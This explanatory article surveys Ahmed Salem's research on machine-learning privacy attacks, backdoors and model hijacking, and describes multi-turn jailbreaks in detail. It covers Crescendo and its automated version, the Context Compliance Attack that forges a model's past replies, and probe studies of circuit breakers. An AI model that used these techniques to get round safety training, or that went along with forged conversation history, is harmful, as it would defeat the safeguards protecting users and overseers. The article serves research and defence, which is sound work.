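# Ahmed Salem's research on machine learning privacy attacks and multi-turn jailbreaks

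## Ahmed Salem's career and the claims his work supports

Ahmed Salem is a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. His Microsoft profile lists him as a Senior Researcher at the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the group that deals with security flaws in Microsoft's products. He has co-written papers on how models leak their training data, how users can talk chatbots into giving answers they were trained to refuse, and how to protect AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to act, for example by sending email or making payments.

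Salem earned his doctorate from Saarland University in Germany, where he worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Michael Backes supervised it, and Salem's website also credits the guidance of Yang Zhang, a co-author of most of his early papers. During his doctorate, he spent three months as an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. He returned there as a postdoctoral researcher in February 2022, according to CISPA's *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), and defended his thesis that October. The BlueHat Podcast, a Microsoft programme about security, introduced him during his Cambridge years as a researcher in confidential computing, the field that tries to keep data secret even while a computer is processing it. He later moved to MSRC.

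Some of his earliest work had little to do with AI, including a method for finding similar patients in medical databases without exposing their records. His doctorate dealt mainly with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an outsider could work out whose records a classifier was trained on, with fewer advantages than earlier attacks had needed. Later papers from Saarbrücken examined what information a model leaks when its owner updates it, and how to tamper with a model during training.

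At Microsoft he moved to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) extended his earlier work on leaks from classifiers to language models. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) targeted a chatbot's refusals instead of its training data, with an attack they named Crescendo. By 2025 he was working on agents. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), including Salem, published a dataset of attacks from a public hacking challenge in *LLMail-Inject*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) described FIDES, an agent design that keeps track of which information it can trust.

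In most of this work, Salem and his co-authors tend to take a known attack and test how many of the attacker's resources they can remove before it stops working. Often they can remove most of them.

Nearly all of Salem's research is joint work, and readers can rarely tell which parts are his. The exceptions come from doctoral theses that describe each person's contribution. In his own thesis, *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models*, Salem (2022) says that the idea behind *ML-Leaks* came out of a discussion between Zhang and another co-author, Mathias Humbert. Salem and Zhang designed the attacks together, and Salem designed the defences and ran the experiments. He also did all the work, from the idea to the evaluation, on an attack that makes a model perform a second task without its owner's knowledge. According to Rui Wen's thesis, Salem designed and programmed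 the algorithm for a joint paper on backdoors (behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), while Wen ran the evaluation. Individual contributions to the Microsoft papers are harder to separate; *LLMail-Inject* alone has 25 authors.

### How a model learns, and what its confidence gives away

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a classifier, a developer collects examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat", "dog" or "fox". The parameters start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's output with the label, and slightly changes each parameter in the way that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this for every photograph, usually going through the whole collection many times, and the model learns to recognise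 cats without anyone writing a rule for it.

In his thesis, Salem writes the trained classifier as M(x) = y, where x is the input as a list of numbers and y lists the model's confidence that each label is correct. In a typical classifier, these confidences add up to 1.

Take an attacker who holds two photographs of similar cats. The classifier learned from one of them and has never seen the other. The attacker submits both and gets these scores back (the figures are invented):

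| Photograph | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Never seen before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An ordinary user sees "cat" twice, but the attacker looks at the 0.98. Models tend to overfit, meaning they fit the quirks of their training examples too closely, so they often give those examples higher scores than new ones of the same kind. A crude attacker could therefore guess that any photograph with a top score above 0.9 was in the training data. The guess will sometimes be wrong, since a very clear picture of an unfamiliar cat may also score 0.98 and a blurred picture from the training data may score 0.6. Because one striking example proves little, researchers test such a rule on many records.

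Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. This harms nobody when the records are cat photographs, but it can when they are medical. If a hospital trains a model only on people who have a certain disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the hospital's files.

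Language models have the same weakness because they also produce confidence scores. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of whatever actually came next. If a phone number appears often enough after someone's name, the model may assign the digits such high probabilities that it writes them out when a stranger types the name.

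### What safety training adds

A model trained only to continue text will continue almost anything, including a request for instructions to build a weapon. So developers train it further, on examples or with rewards, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This is safety training, which many papers call alignment. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

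Safety training leaves most of what a model learned earlier in place. Russinovich and colleagues describe a gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do, and they see a jailbreak (input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse) as an attempt to narrow that gap. This explains why jailbreaks are possible, since the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything.

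A model's willingness to comply with harmful requests can also change after release. *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), which Salem co-wrote, and the accompanying Microsoft post (2026) report that further training with the same method developers use to improve a model's behaviour can undo its safety training.

### How security researchers describe an attacker

"Is this model secure?" has no answer until somebody says against whom. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants. In the cat example the attacker knows the photographs, can send inputs and read the scores without seeing the model's internals (black-box access), and wants to find out whether a photograph was in the training data. Salem puts all of this into one line:

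A : (x, M, K) → {0, 1}

The attack A takes a record x, the target model M and the attacker's outside knowledge K, and predicts whether x was in the training data (1) or not (0).

Much of the argument over such attacks is about how much the attacker must already know, because an attack that requires privileged knowledge isn't much of a discovery. The first membership inference attack on machine learning models assumed that the attacker could train several imitations of the target (shadow models), knew how the target was built, and had data similar to the target's training data. Salem and colleagues dropped all three assumptions, which matters more for the practical danger than a small gain in accuracy would.

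Researchers sometimes describe a threat model as a game. *SoK* (2022), which Salem co-wrote, uses this approach. Its title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper. In a simple version of the game, a referee tosses a coin to decide whether a record goes into the training data, trains the model, and asks the attacker to guess how the coin landed. An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. One who reliably does better is getting information out of the model, and the margin above one half measures how much.

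The problem changes with what the attacker can do. Someone who can add examples to the training data doesn't need to read confidence scores. Salem gave CISPA the example of an apple labelled as a banana, which misleads the model that learns from it. With a chatbot, the attacker is usually the user, who can only type and tries to jailbreak the model, meaning to get an answer it would normally refuse. With an agent, the attacker may be a stranger who never talks to the model. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the stranger sends the user an email with hidden instructions, and the agent reads the email and follows them against the user's wishes. Watching for suspicious users won't help much here, because the user is the victim.

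### Three claims

*ML-Leaks* concludes that training data is exposed even to weak attackers, and calls the risk more severe than people had previously thought. Critics reply that the measured leaks overstate the danger, because the attack exploits the gap between a model's confidence on examples it was trained on and new ones, and that gap is smaller in models that overfit less. Salem's own defences rely on the same fact, since he tried to protect classifiers by reducing overfitting. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how closely real models resemble the ones in the experiments.

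*Safety training that resists single requests can fail over a conversation.* In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) describe an attack that gets around a model's alignment through a series of messages that gradually lead it on, without needing a single clever prompt. Some critics attribute much of the success of such attacks to repeated tries, because an attacker who can start again after every refusal will eventually get lucky. Others expect better defences to stop them, and *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, holds that solid defence is possible. Microsoft responded to Crescendo by changing the software behind its AI products, including the Copilot assistants, and said the aim was to mitigate the attack.

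In the article *The Price of Intelligence*, Salem and his co-authors argue that jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's confident statement of things that are false) are inherent weaknesses of language models, so protection must also come from the system around them. The summary in Communications of the ACM still calls the problem "significant but surmountable". The idea is that engineers should assume the model will sometimes fail and build the rest of the system so that a failure does little harm.

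Salem was already leaning this way before he published on chatbots. In the closing chapter of his thesis, he complained that most defences deal with one type of attack, that stopping one attack can make another work better, and that few defences come with any proof. He wanted guarantees like those of differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training process outputs. But differential privacy can't stop somebody from hijacking a model during training, so he proposed combining several defences at different stages of a model's life. This is still some way from building safeguards around an agent, but it shows the same distrust of any single safeguard.

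Others expect more from better-trained models, and they have evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by Huawei researchers, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The researchers credit the reasoning for much of the advantage. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* says that the best models are better than older or smaller ones at spotting malicious requests, but that training cannot remove the risk, because a language model picks its words partly at random from the likely ones. The Huawei researchers also found that commercial services were at risk where users could write the opening words of the model's reply, and called for safeguards beyond training, in how companies build and deploy these systems.

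## How training data can leak from a model or be used to tamper with it

### How little an attacker needs

Reza Shokri and colleagues published the first membership inference attack on machine learning models in 2017, but it took a lot of work to run. When Salem and colleagues re-ran it for comparison, they trained ten shadow models and then a separate attack model for every label, so a dataset with 100 labels needed 100 attack models. In *ML-Leaks*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2019, they tried to get the same result with less work.

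They used eight datasets: handwritten digits, faces, newsgroup posts, shopping records, location check-ins, census records, and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 labels. They report precision (the share of flagged records that were in the training data) and recall (the share of training records that the attack flagged). Half the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing gives a precision of about 0.5.

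The best-equipped attacker in *ML-Leaks* has data similar to the target model's and trains one shadow model on half of it. The attacker then queries the shadow model with every record and labels each one as a member (used in training) or a non-member. A small attack model learns to tell the two apart from the three highest scores for each record. To test a new record, the attacker sends it to the target and passes the top three scores to the attack model. On CIFAR-100 this gave a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for Shokri's much larger set-up.

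This attacker doesn't need to know much about the target's design. On the shopping records, the attack's precision fell from 0.89 to only 0.86 when the shadow model's main settings were half the target's. Picking the wrong type of classifier weakened the attack, but the researchers mostly solved this by training several types and pooling their scores. The attack also worked on a model trained through Google's commercial service, where customers couldn't see the type of classifier.

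A second attacker has no data resembling the target's and trains the shadow model on an unrelated dataset. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack on CIFAR-100 photographs still had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. This can work because the attack model's only input is three numbers, and overconfidence affects them in much the same way for both datasets. The attack fails for some other pairs of datasets, where overconfidence looks different.

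The last attacker trains no model and relies on the crude threshold rule from the cat example. No single threshold suited every dataset, so the researchers gave the target model random inputs, which were almost certainly not in its training data, and set the threshold so that only 10% of these inputs scored above it. On several datasets, the model's highest score for each input separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8. (AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The results were only slightly worse than with a shadow model, mainly in precision.

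### Overfitting, and defences against it

The attacks worked better on some classifiers than on others. The census classifier was only 2 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, and the attack on it was no better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 classifier had a gap of 78 points and labelled only 22% of new photographs correctly, so the most striking figures in *ML-Leaks* come from a model that had memorised its training data and learned little else. The results on Google's service are better evidence of a practical risk, because few companies would want to sell a model as inaccurate as the CIFAR-100 classifier.

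Dropout, one of the two defences in *ML-Leaks*, randomly switches off a fixed share of a neural network's connections at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. With half the connections off, the attack's precision on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. Dropout made the classifier more accurate on more than half of the datasets, but it didn't protect the newsgroup posts from the attack.

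Model stacking works for other kinds of classifier too. The owner trains three models on separate parts of the data, so no record directly influences more than one model. Two of the models score each input, and the third turns their scores into the final answer. Stacking cut the attack's precision and recall on the newsgroup posts by 28%, but on the shopping records it reduced the classifier's accuracy more than dropout did.

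*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defense that changes the scores a model outputs, so the owner doesn't have to retrain it. The defender trains their own attack model, looks for a small change to the scores that would reduce that model to random guessing, and hopes the change also fools the real attacker's model. The label with the highest score never changes, so a user who only wants to know whether the picture shows a cat still gets the same answer.

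An attacker can still exploit that unchanged label. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues ignored the scores, made small random changes to a record, and checked whether the label changed. Models tend to keep the correct label more often for records they were trained on. On a shopping dataset, *MemGuard* reduced a score-based attack's accuracy from 86.1% to 50%, equivalent to guessing, while the label-only attack reached 87.4% with or without the defence. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that such attacks also perform poorly when they must avoid false alarms. *MemGuard* masked the leak in the scores without reducing the overfitting that caused it. *ML-Leaks* had already rejected hiding the scores as a valid defence, because attackers can copy a model using only its labels.

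Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested ways of reducing overfitting, including dropout. Only differential privacy and a very strong penalty on large parameters consistently reduced the leak, and both made the classifier noticeably worse. Differentially private training hurt performance much less when it started from a model already trained on non-private data.

A hospital that sends scans to an online classifier has to trust the company running it with its data. In *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) proposed running the model on the customer's side, so that the scans stay there. The model runs inside a guarded environment that gives the provider as much control as its own server would. They combined this with defences against membership inference and model theft, because a customer can still attack a model through its answers.

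### What an update gives away

An attacker can only use membership inference to learn about a record they already hold. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tried to learn about records the attacker has never seen. Their attacker sends the same 100 inputs to a model before and after its owner updates it with new data, then compares the scores. When the owner had updated a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single photograph, the attacker could infer the photograph's label with 96% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers could also roughly reconstruct the photograph.

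The attack is less accurate when the update is larger. With 100 new photographs, it identified the most common label among them only 29% of the time. Salem and colleagues call their set-up simplified, and companies do rarely update a model with one photograph. But a small hospital that adds a few patients at a time might come close enough to that set-up to be a concern.

### Most of the alarms may be false

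The main objection to this line of work is about how researchers measure an attack's success. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 people are in a model's training data, and that an attack flags 70% of members and 40% of everyone else. On a test set made up half of members, it would be right 65% of the time, which looks like a serious leak. In the whole population, it would flag 700 members and 39,600 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be members.

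Even with the best *ML-Leaks* result, most flags would be wrong in the same population of 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members. A precision and recall of 0.95 on a test split evenly between members and non-members imply that the attack flags 5% of non-members. It would therefore make 950 correct flags and 4,950 false ones.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argue that researchers should fix a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and report how many members an attack still finds. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Only the first can hurt someone, even though both have the same average accuracy.

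They then attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that classified 92% of new photographs correctly, using the simple rule that the better the model does on a photograph, the more likely it is a member. The rule had an average accuracy of 60%, but of the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Some of these photographs were just easy to classify, like the clear picture of an unfamiliar cat. The rule could reliably identify only non-members, because a model rarely does badly on its own training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of most attacks that don't adjust for how hard each example is, including those on language models.

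Carlini and colleagues re-tested eight earlier attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Shokri's attack identified 1.6% of the CIFAR-100 images the model was trained on. Carlini's team didn't test *ML-Leaks*, but its attack with one shadow model is a simplified version of Shokri's and would probably do no better.

Their own attack, LiRA, found 27.6%. It trains up to 256 shadow models, half with the record and half without, and checks which group's confidence is closer to the target model's. This corrects for photographs that are easy to classify, since both groups are confident about those. *ML-Leaks* was right that an attacker with almost no resources can detect some signal, but being sure about a particular person seems to require many of the resources it did without. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the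 art where the attacker can train enough shadow models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports finding over 25% more members than strong competing attacks at low false-alarm rates.

At the lowest false-alarm rates, LiRA worked better against CIFAR-10 classifiers than against one trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, although the CIFAR-10 models overfitted less. Reducing overfitting helps protect the average person in the training data, but it may not protect people whose data is unusual.

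### A limit that holds against any attacker

Each new attack can make an old defence look worse, so a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet would be better. Such a guarantee requires a precise definition of the attacker's goal. *SoK* defines five such goals as games like the coin toss described earlier: detecting membership, inferring a missing attribute of a record, reconstructing a record, learning a statistical property of the whole dataset, and telling apart two datasets that differ in one record.

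The game measures the risk to an average person if the referee picks the record at random, and to the most exposed person if the attacker picks it. The researchers proved that protection against membership inference in the basic game does not guarantee protection against reconstruction, because the reconstruction game gives the attacker every other record in the dataset. They also proved that if an attacker can't tell which of two nearly identical datasets a model was trained on, the model is protected against all the other attacks except those that learn statistical properties.

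Privacy managers have to combine attack results, mathematical guarantees and legal guidance into one decision, and *SoK* reports that games have helped in early discussions with them. On The BlueHat Podcast, Salem and his *SoK* co-author Giovanni Cherubin discussed how academia and industry see privacy.

Hiding the difference between nearly identical datasets is what differential privacy does. Replacing one record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the number that sets the strength of the protection. One possible outcome is that the attacker flags the record. If the record was in the training data, the probability of this is the true-positive rate; if it wasn't, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

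true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

(The version most developers use adds a tiny allowance, often around 1 in 100,000.) At ε = 1, no attacker who accepts 1% false alarms can find more than 2.7% of members. In the population of 100,000, that is at most 27 correct flags against 990 false ones.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so for an attacker with 1% false alarms, the formula's upper bound on the true-positive rate is above 100% and sets no limit. Developers still use such values because stronger protection needs more noise during training, which makes the model worse. They are counting on real attackers being weaker than the ones the mathematics allows for, who can watch and even interfere with the training.

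In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz, Salem and colleagues found a way to check a differential privacy guarantee with less computation. An auditor attacks the system many times, counts the hits and false alarms, and works out how large the guarantee's parameter, ε, must be to allow them. In their example, the auditor trains 200 models, 100 with a chosen record and 100 with a substitute. The attack flags 65 of the first group as trained on the chosen record, and 25 of the second. Since 0.65 is 2.6 times 0.25, e^ε must be at least 2.6, and ε at least 0.96.

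With only 200 models, though, the measured error rates depend partly on chance. An older method calculates a plausible range for each error rate and combines the extremes, which puts ε between 0.295 and 1.489. Both rates are unlikely to be extreme at once, so the new method weighs how likely each pair of rates is. This narrows the range to between 0.522 and 1.268, with 90% probability. In experiments on real models, the ranges shrank by up to 40%. The researchers also tested many records on each model, which cut the number of models they had to train by up to a factor of 100. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) later extended the approach to a more detailed form of differential privacy.

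For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 10, attacks on average photographs gave estimates of ε between 0.005 and 0.17, and attacks on the most exposed photographs gave estimates between 0.15 and 6.4. An audit like this can reveal a broken guarantee, but a low estimate only means that the attacks the auditor tried were weak.

### Personal details in language models

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* tests what differential privacy does for the people a text mentions. The researchers took GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, and trained it further on court cases, company emails or reviews of healthcare providers. They then tried three attacks. The results for the court cases, with the second-largest version of GPT-2, were:

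| Attack | What the attacker has | Success without defences | Success at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: collect personal details from text the model writes | Access to the model | 23% of details found | 3% |
| Reconstruction: fill in a blacked-out name | Also the surrounding text | 18% correct | 1% |
| Inference: choose the missing detail from a list of 100 | Also the list | 70% correct | 8% |

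At ε = 8 the formula guarantees almost no protection, yet the leak shrank to a fraction of its former size, so the developers' gamble worked here. The remaining 3% is probably there because differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but the same name may appear in many records. If ten colleagues email each other about Jane's illness, the training can protect each email and the model may still learn that Jane is ill. In the unprotected models, details that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often.

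Removing names before training cut extraction to zero in the tests. But the researchers used the same kind of software to remove personal details and to count them, so the count would miss any details that the removal had missed.

Companies can adapt a language model to private data without the expense of retraining all of it. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Soft prompt tuning trains a string of numbers that goes in front of every input, and in-context learning just puts examples in the prompt. *Last One Standing* (2023), which Salem wrote with Wen and others, compares how well the three methods resist membership inference, backdoors and model theft, and finds that none is safest against all three attacks. Data that appears only in a prompt can also leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), attackers used harmless-looking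 requests to recover four-digit secrets from the prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases.

Duan and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that attacks mostly did little better than guessing on the huge collections of text on which language models first learn. They tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. One likely reason is that such models see each text only a few times among billions of others. Another is that so much online text repeats other text that it's unclear what counts as a non-member. Some earlier attacks succeeded because the non-members were newer than the members, so the attacks could tell them apart by date.

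In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether those attacks were too weak. They trained the many shadow models that LiRA needs and ran it on language models with up to 1 billion parameters. LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and many of its predictions about individual texts changed with the randomness of training.

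These results don't contradict the GPT-2 study, because its models were trained repeatedly on a small private dataset. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters has more reason to worry about leaks than someone whose blog post was one of billions of pages in the training data.

### Tampering with training

An attacker who can influence a model's training may want to change what the model does. Early backdoors in image classifiers used a fixed trigger, such as a small square in one corner, which defenders could search for. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, varied the trigger's pattern and position and got past existing defences. *BadNL* (2021) applied backdoors to text, using triggers ranging from single characters to sentences that leave the meaning largely intact.

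The second-task attack from Salem's thesis is called model hijacking. In *Get a Model!* (2022), Salem, Backes and Zhang disguised the data for their own task as ordinary training data for the owner's task. The model still did the owner's task, so the owner had little reason to suspect an attack. The owner could end up paying for a service that someone else used illegally, and being blamed for it. *Two-in-One* (2023) extended the attack to models that write text, such as translation systems.

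Owners can use the same kind of hidden training to prove that somebody has copied their language model. In *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024), Russinovich and Salem describe a way to do this called Chain and Hash. The owner chooses a set of questions and a list of possible answers, and a cryptographic function of all of them determines which answer goes with which question. The owner then trains the model to give those answers. If a suspect model gives them too, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. With 100 possible answers, a model without this training would match three questions about once in a million tries. Because the function fixed the pairs, the owner can't easily have made them up after seeing the suspect model's answers.

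## Crescendo and whether safety training can withstand a conversation

In early 2023, Microsoft was about to put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and wanted to find ways of making the model misbehave before the public did. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research helped with the testing. In *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Russinovich recalled that when the two compared notes, they found they had each discovered the trick behind Crescendo. Salem joined them later, investigated why it worked and built a tool to automate it. The 2024 paper by Russinovich and colleagues appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

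A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question, such as one about the history of a subject. The model's reply usually mentions something closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker asks for more about that, referring to the reply instead of naming the subject directly. A few steps later, the model writes what it would have refused to write at the start.

Many older jailbreaks rely on openly malicious text, which a company can train a filter to recognise once it is published. A filter that reads only the user's messages will find very little to flag in a Crescendo attack, because most of the incriminating words are in the model's replies.

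### A test with a swear word

Russinovich and colleagues examined the effect with a fairly harmless goal, getting a model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 70b, which anyone can download, because they could read the probability it gave to each possible next word. Its refusals tended to start with "I", as in "I cannot", and its compliant answers with "Sure", so they took the probability of "Sure" as the chance of success.

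The conversation had three messages. The first asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a short history of the f-word, and the third for a paragraph "using it". The researchers then left messages out or changed them:

| Messages sent | Chance that the model complies with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
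| First, second, then the third with the f-word in place of "it" | Under 1% |

The model would probably refuse to give a history of the f-word if asked at the start of a conversation, but it almost always complied after a general history of swearing. So a refusal depends on the earlier conversation as well as the current request.

The last two rows are stranger because both conversations end with a request for the same paragraph and differ only in whether the user names the word. The safety training seems to have made this model respond much more to particular words in the latest message than to the message's meaning.

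The researchers also gave the model its own earlier reply one sentence at a time before making the final request. The chance of success generally rose with each sentence, except when a sentence reminded the model that the word is controversial. It still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, which suggests that the build-up of related text matters more than any one phrase. But all of this comes from one short conversation with one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

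### How often the attack succeeds

The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand to see whether it worked on requests that matter more. They tried ten tasks, in categories such as illegal activities, self-harm, misinformation and hate speech, on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They made up to four attempts at each task, and when a model refused, they usually edited the message and sent it again. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of the 69, both with Google's Gemini Pro, a filter blocked the finished answer until they used a version without it.

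Salem's tool, Crescendomation, does the same thing without a person. GPT-4 reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times. GPT-4 also judges whether the target has done the task. Its judgments sometimes acknowledged that the task was done but did not mark it as a success because that would violate its safety rules. The researchers added another GPT-4 check to overturn such verdicts.

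They ran the tool ten times on each of 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and compared it with four other automated attacks. PAIR keeps rewriting a single prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Contextual Interaction Attack prepares a series of questions in advance, and Chain of Attack also works over several turns.

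| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, binary | Gemini-Pro, average | Gemini-Pro, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The average is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The binary score is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, and ten attempts can push it far above the average. If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The attack would score 20% on the first measure and about 89% on the second. (Chain of Attack has the same score on both because the researchers ran it in its default set-up instead of ten times.)

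Some tasks are harder than others, which lowers the binary score. If all 50 had been equally hard, PAIR's average of 40% on GPT-4 would have given a binary score above 99%. Its binary score was 76% because it failed every time on 12 tasks, while Crescendo failed every time on only one. The binary score matters more if an attacker can retry without limit, and the average is more informative if a company watches for repeated refusals and closes the account.

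The paper reports that Crescendo outperforms the other attacks on GPT-4 by "29-61%". The 29% is the 16.2-point gap between Crescendo's average and PAIR's, divided by Crescendo's own score of 56.2. Dividing by PAIR's score, the more usual way to state an improvement, would give about 41%. The paper's calculation therefore understates Crescendo's relative improvement, but a reader could easily take 29% to mean 29 percentage points.

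GPT-4's use as the attacker, the judge and one of the two targets is a bigger reason for caution. The researchers checked the highest-scoring answers by hand, which helps catch false successes among them, but relied on the judge for the rest. Both target models are also now very old.

### Is it the conversation or the extra chances?

Crescendomation uses retries, which gives some support to the critics who attribute the success of such attacks to repeated attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that "attack success rate" sometimes means the result of one try and sometimes the best of several. They say comparing the two is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

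Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much the extra chances matter. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful tasks, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with only ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, so persistence accounted for much of its success. Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, and on the other three models it changed by about three points or less.

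The choice of judge also inflated some attacks' scores. When three different judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, one attack's score on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's dropped from 74.2% to 64.8%. With both the tight budget and the three judges, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of tasks against GPT-4o and 18.3% against the newer GPT-5. It was the best of the five attacks on three of the four models and came second on GPT-5.

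This is good evidence that Crescendo doesn't depend on dozens of attempts, though it still benefits from a few retries within a conversation. In Russinovich and colleagues' original tests on GPT-4, one political misinformation task succeeded every time without retries, but a hate-speech task was hard without them.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues compared two versions of a small Llama-3 model to find out what the conversation does inside a model. One had ordinary safety training. The other also had "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the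 time on the ordinary version and 54.2% of the time on the one with circuit breakers.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. It was more than 99% accurate on single-message examples. For each of five successful Crescendo conversations, they gave the model the same final reply, preceded by more and more of the conversation. As they added turns, the probe tended to classify less of the reply as harmful, and adding just one earlier turn usually caused a sharp drop. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the probe classified much more of the reply as harmful.

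Their explanation is that no message in the conversation contains enough harmful context to push the model's internal activity into the region where refusals happen. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the forbidden answer, but its internal activity still resembles its activity for a harmless answer. This fits the swear-word test, where naming the word outright made the model refuse again.

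The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from five conversations and two small, closely related models. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, it may partly have been reacting to some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

They also pasted each whole conversation into a single message. The probe's readings hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked, so splitting the conversation into turns seems to matter little in itself. The conversation helps an attacker because it gets the model to write context that the attacker would otherwise have to write.

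### Forging the conversation

An attacker can also make up the model's side of the conversation. Many AI services keep no record of what the model has said, so the user's software sends the whole history with every new message, and the model continues from whatever it receives. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), Russinovich and Salem describe the Context Compliance Attack, in which the user adds an invented reply to that history so that the model appears to have already been cooperating. Microsoft's post with the same title (2025) reports that this worked against most leading AI systems.

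A company can guard against a faked conversation history by keeping the history on its own servers, as Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT do, or by adding a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Neither measure stops Crescendo, because its conversation history is genuine. They also do little for models that people run on their own computers, where the user controls everything the model receives.

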